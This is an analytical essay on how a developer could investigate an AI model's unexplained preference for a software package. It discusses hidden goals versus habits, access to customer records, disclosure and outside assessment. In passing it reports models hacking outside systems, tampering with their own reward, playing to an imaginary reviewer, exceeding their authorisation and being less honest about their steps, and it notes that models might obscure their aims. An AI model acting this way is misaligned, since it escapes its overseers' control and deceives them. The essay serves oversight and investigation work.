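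### From cause to intent

If only the new model favours the package, and does so without the web pages and templates, the developer has shown that the model causes the pattern. The model could still be acting from a learned habit or a hidden goal, since either could produce the same counts. To tell them apart, the developer has to change something that would matter only to a model with a goal, such as by stating in the replay that a different organisation now controls the package. A model with a hidden goal of benefiting the original owner might then stop choosing the package, while a model acting from habit would probably keep choosing it.

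Anthropic took a similar approach to the hacking incidents it disclosed in July. It reran the models with targeted changes to their environment and inspected their internal activity to find out whether they had realised they were on the real internet. At the end of August, it knew what the models had done but had not determined how much they knew.

The developer can also test a suspected cause by recreating it. Anthropic suspected that training tasks that reward cheating had contributed to the incidents, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that such training can cause this behaviour, but weaker evidence that it caused the July incidents. For the package, the developer could train two small models, one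 with the documents that mention it and one without. If only the model trained with the documents acquired the preference, they would be the likely source, though someone might have planted them.

Finding no hidden purpose in the model's reasoning is only weak evidence against intent, because future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their aims, as Williams and colleagues warn.

Once the developer has proved the cause, it can take most urgent steps without knowing why the model chose the package. It can stop the release, return customers to the old version, instruct the model to avoid the package, and warn the registry. Intent matters when the developer decides whether to trust the model's other work, including any analysis of its own records, and whether to keep using the model inside the company. Intent also affects the repair, because training the model to avoid one package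 could remove a habit but leave a hidden goal in place.

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its measured behaviour rather than its motives. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) adds that OpenAI found it less honest about its steps than GPT-6 Astra.

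### Who may open customers' records

Tracing the affected companies doesn't require permission to read their sessions, because software could match the package's name to about 1,820 companies in a month without anyone reading the text. To check whether users had asked for the package, staff could read a random 50 of the month's 2,000 relevant sessions. If user demand explained the rise, users would have asked for the package in about 45 of the 50.

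Developers have published more about who approves a model than about who may inspect customers' records. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data. This helps protect the data, but someone must then be able to grant access for an investigation.

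It is also unclear who is responsible for withdrawing a model. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that researchers at Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI analyzed what three leading developers had disclosed. They found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit ended, but no named role for withdrawing it. Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, describes a proposal for developers to decide on triggers and responsibilities before an incident.

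A reasonable rule would require two people to approve access, one from outside the investigating team. They should record in writing the evidence, which fields and how many sessions staff may open, and when the permission ends. The system should log every search, and affected customers should later be able to see the record of access to their data. If customers hold the text, the developer would have to ask them for it. If the developer has only differentially private totals, it cannot trace anyone reliably and would have to warn all 10,000 companies.

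### Telling customers without exposing others

Each affected company needs to know the package, the model version, the dates and which of its own projects to check, but not the other companies' names. The developer could also publish a rounded total and a way to search for the package, which would help companies it could not trace.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) offers a partial template. It covers security flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, not warnings to customers about its own models. A security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it privately to the software's maintainer, and a manager keeps records. In the package case, though, the maintainer might be the attacker or an innocent volunteer whose reputation would suffer from a false accusation. The developer should probably contact the registry first and describe the model's unexplained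 preference without accusing anyone. OpenAI's policy allows it to inform suitable third parties without the maintainer's consent in some circumstances.

Confidentiality is harder to protect when a plan is divided among customers. If the developer told the bank that another customer's security rating was wrong, the bank could easily guess which firm it meant. The developer could instead ask the bank to review the package again, and separately ask the security firm to recheck its rating.

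### Weighing a false alarm

Responding to a false alarm could waste a lot of work. Suppose that, if nobody acted, the package would eventually harm 9,100 companies and each would need 100 hours of repairs, or 910,000 hours in total. A response that would prevent all of this is worthwhile when the chance that the threat is real exceeds the hours of work the response takes divided by 910,000. The hours below are invented to illustrate how much the choice of response matters.

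| Response | Cost in hours | Chance needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn 1,820 companies and tell the model to avoid the package | 3,640, at 2 per company | 0.4% |
| Return 10,000 companies to the old version | 100,000, at 10 per company | 11% |
| Withdraw the model with no close substitute | 1,000,000, at 100 per company | Not justified by this harm alone |

A warning is therefore worthwhile on fairly weak evidence, although frequent false warnings would teach customers to ignore them. A rollback is worthwhile once the version comparison points to the model. Withdrawal makes sense if the developer has reason to expect other hidden behaviour that it can't isolate, because that behaviour could cause much more harm than one package.

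Developers have found it easier to stop their own research than to withdraw a public product. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, then resumed from an earlier copy. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams must now pause the affected activity after a serious security alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

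OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks research requests until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Those are sensible defaults for research, but applying them to customers could halt thousands of businesses over a software fault. A slow attack also leaves more time to confirm the cause. If confirming the package bias took a week, about 400 more companies would install the package, but none would be harmed until someone changed it.

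A model can be hard to withdraw once people depend on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts that OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among users, but soon restored it for paying subscribers because of the backlash. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, officially citing declining use, though The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had also struggled to contain the model's harmful effects. Customers had much clearer evidence of harm in that case than they would have about an obscure package.

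Fear of false alarms can also lead staff to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed as false positives correct warnings about flawed training tasks, which kept the tasks in use for longer. A developer should therefore require a reason for closing an alarm as well as for acting on it.

### What outside assessors can check

A developer has commercial reasons to call an embarrassing pattern harmless, so an outside check would be valuable. METR has the broadest access that either company has announced. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees can use Anthropic's systems much as its own risk assessors do, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. But METR cannot see customer data, so it could examine how Anthropic investigated the package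 but could not check the customers' sessions.

OpenAI's four outside assessors have narrower assignments. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR's assessment covers a single training run. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

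Investigators need time as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results often omitted important details or were wrong. Traffic from 10,000 companies would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

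Assessors with access to the old and new models could still test the cause, using configuration tasks they wrote themselves. They could also replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons. That is better than guessing, but these old chats are a poor substitute for business agents' work.

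Neither method would show how many customers had the package or whether users had requested it. To find out, an assessor could write a counting program and have the developer run it on the real records and release only the totals. The assessor could plant artificial sessions to check that the program counted them. The assessor would still need to confirm that the developer had included all the records, for example by comparing the number of sessions counted with the number billed.
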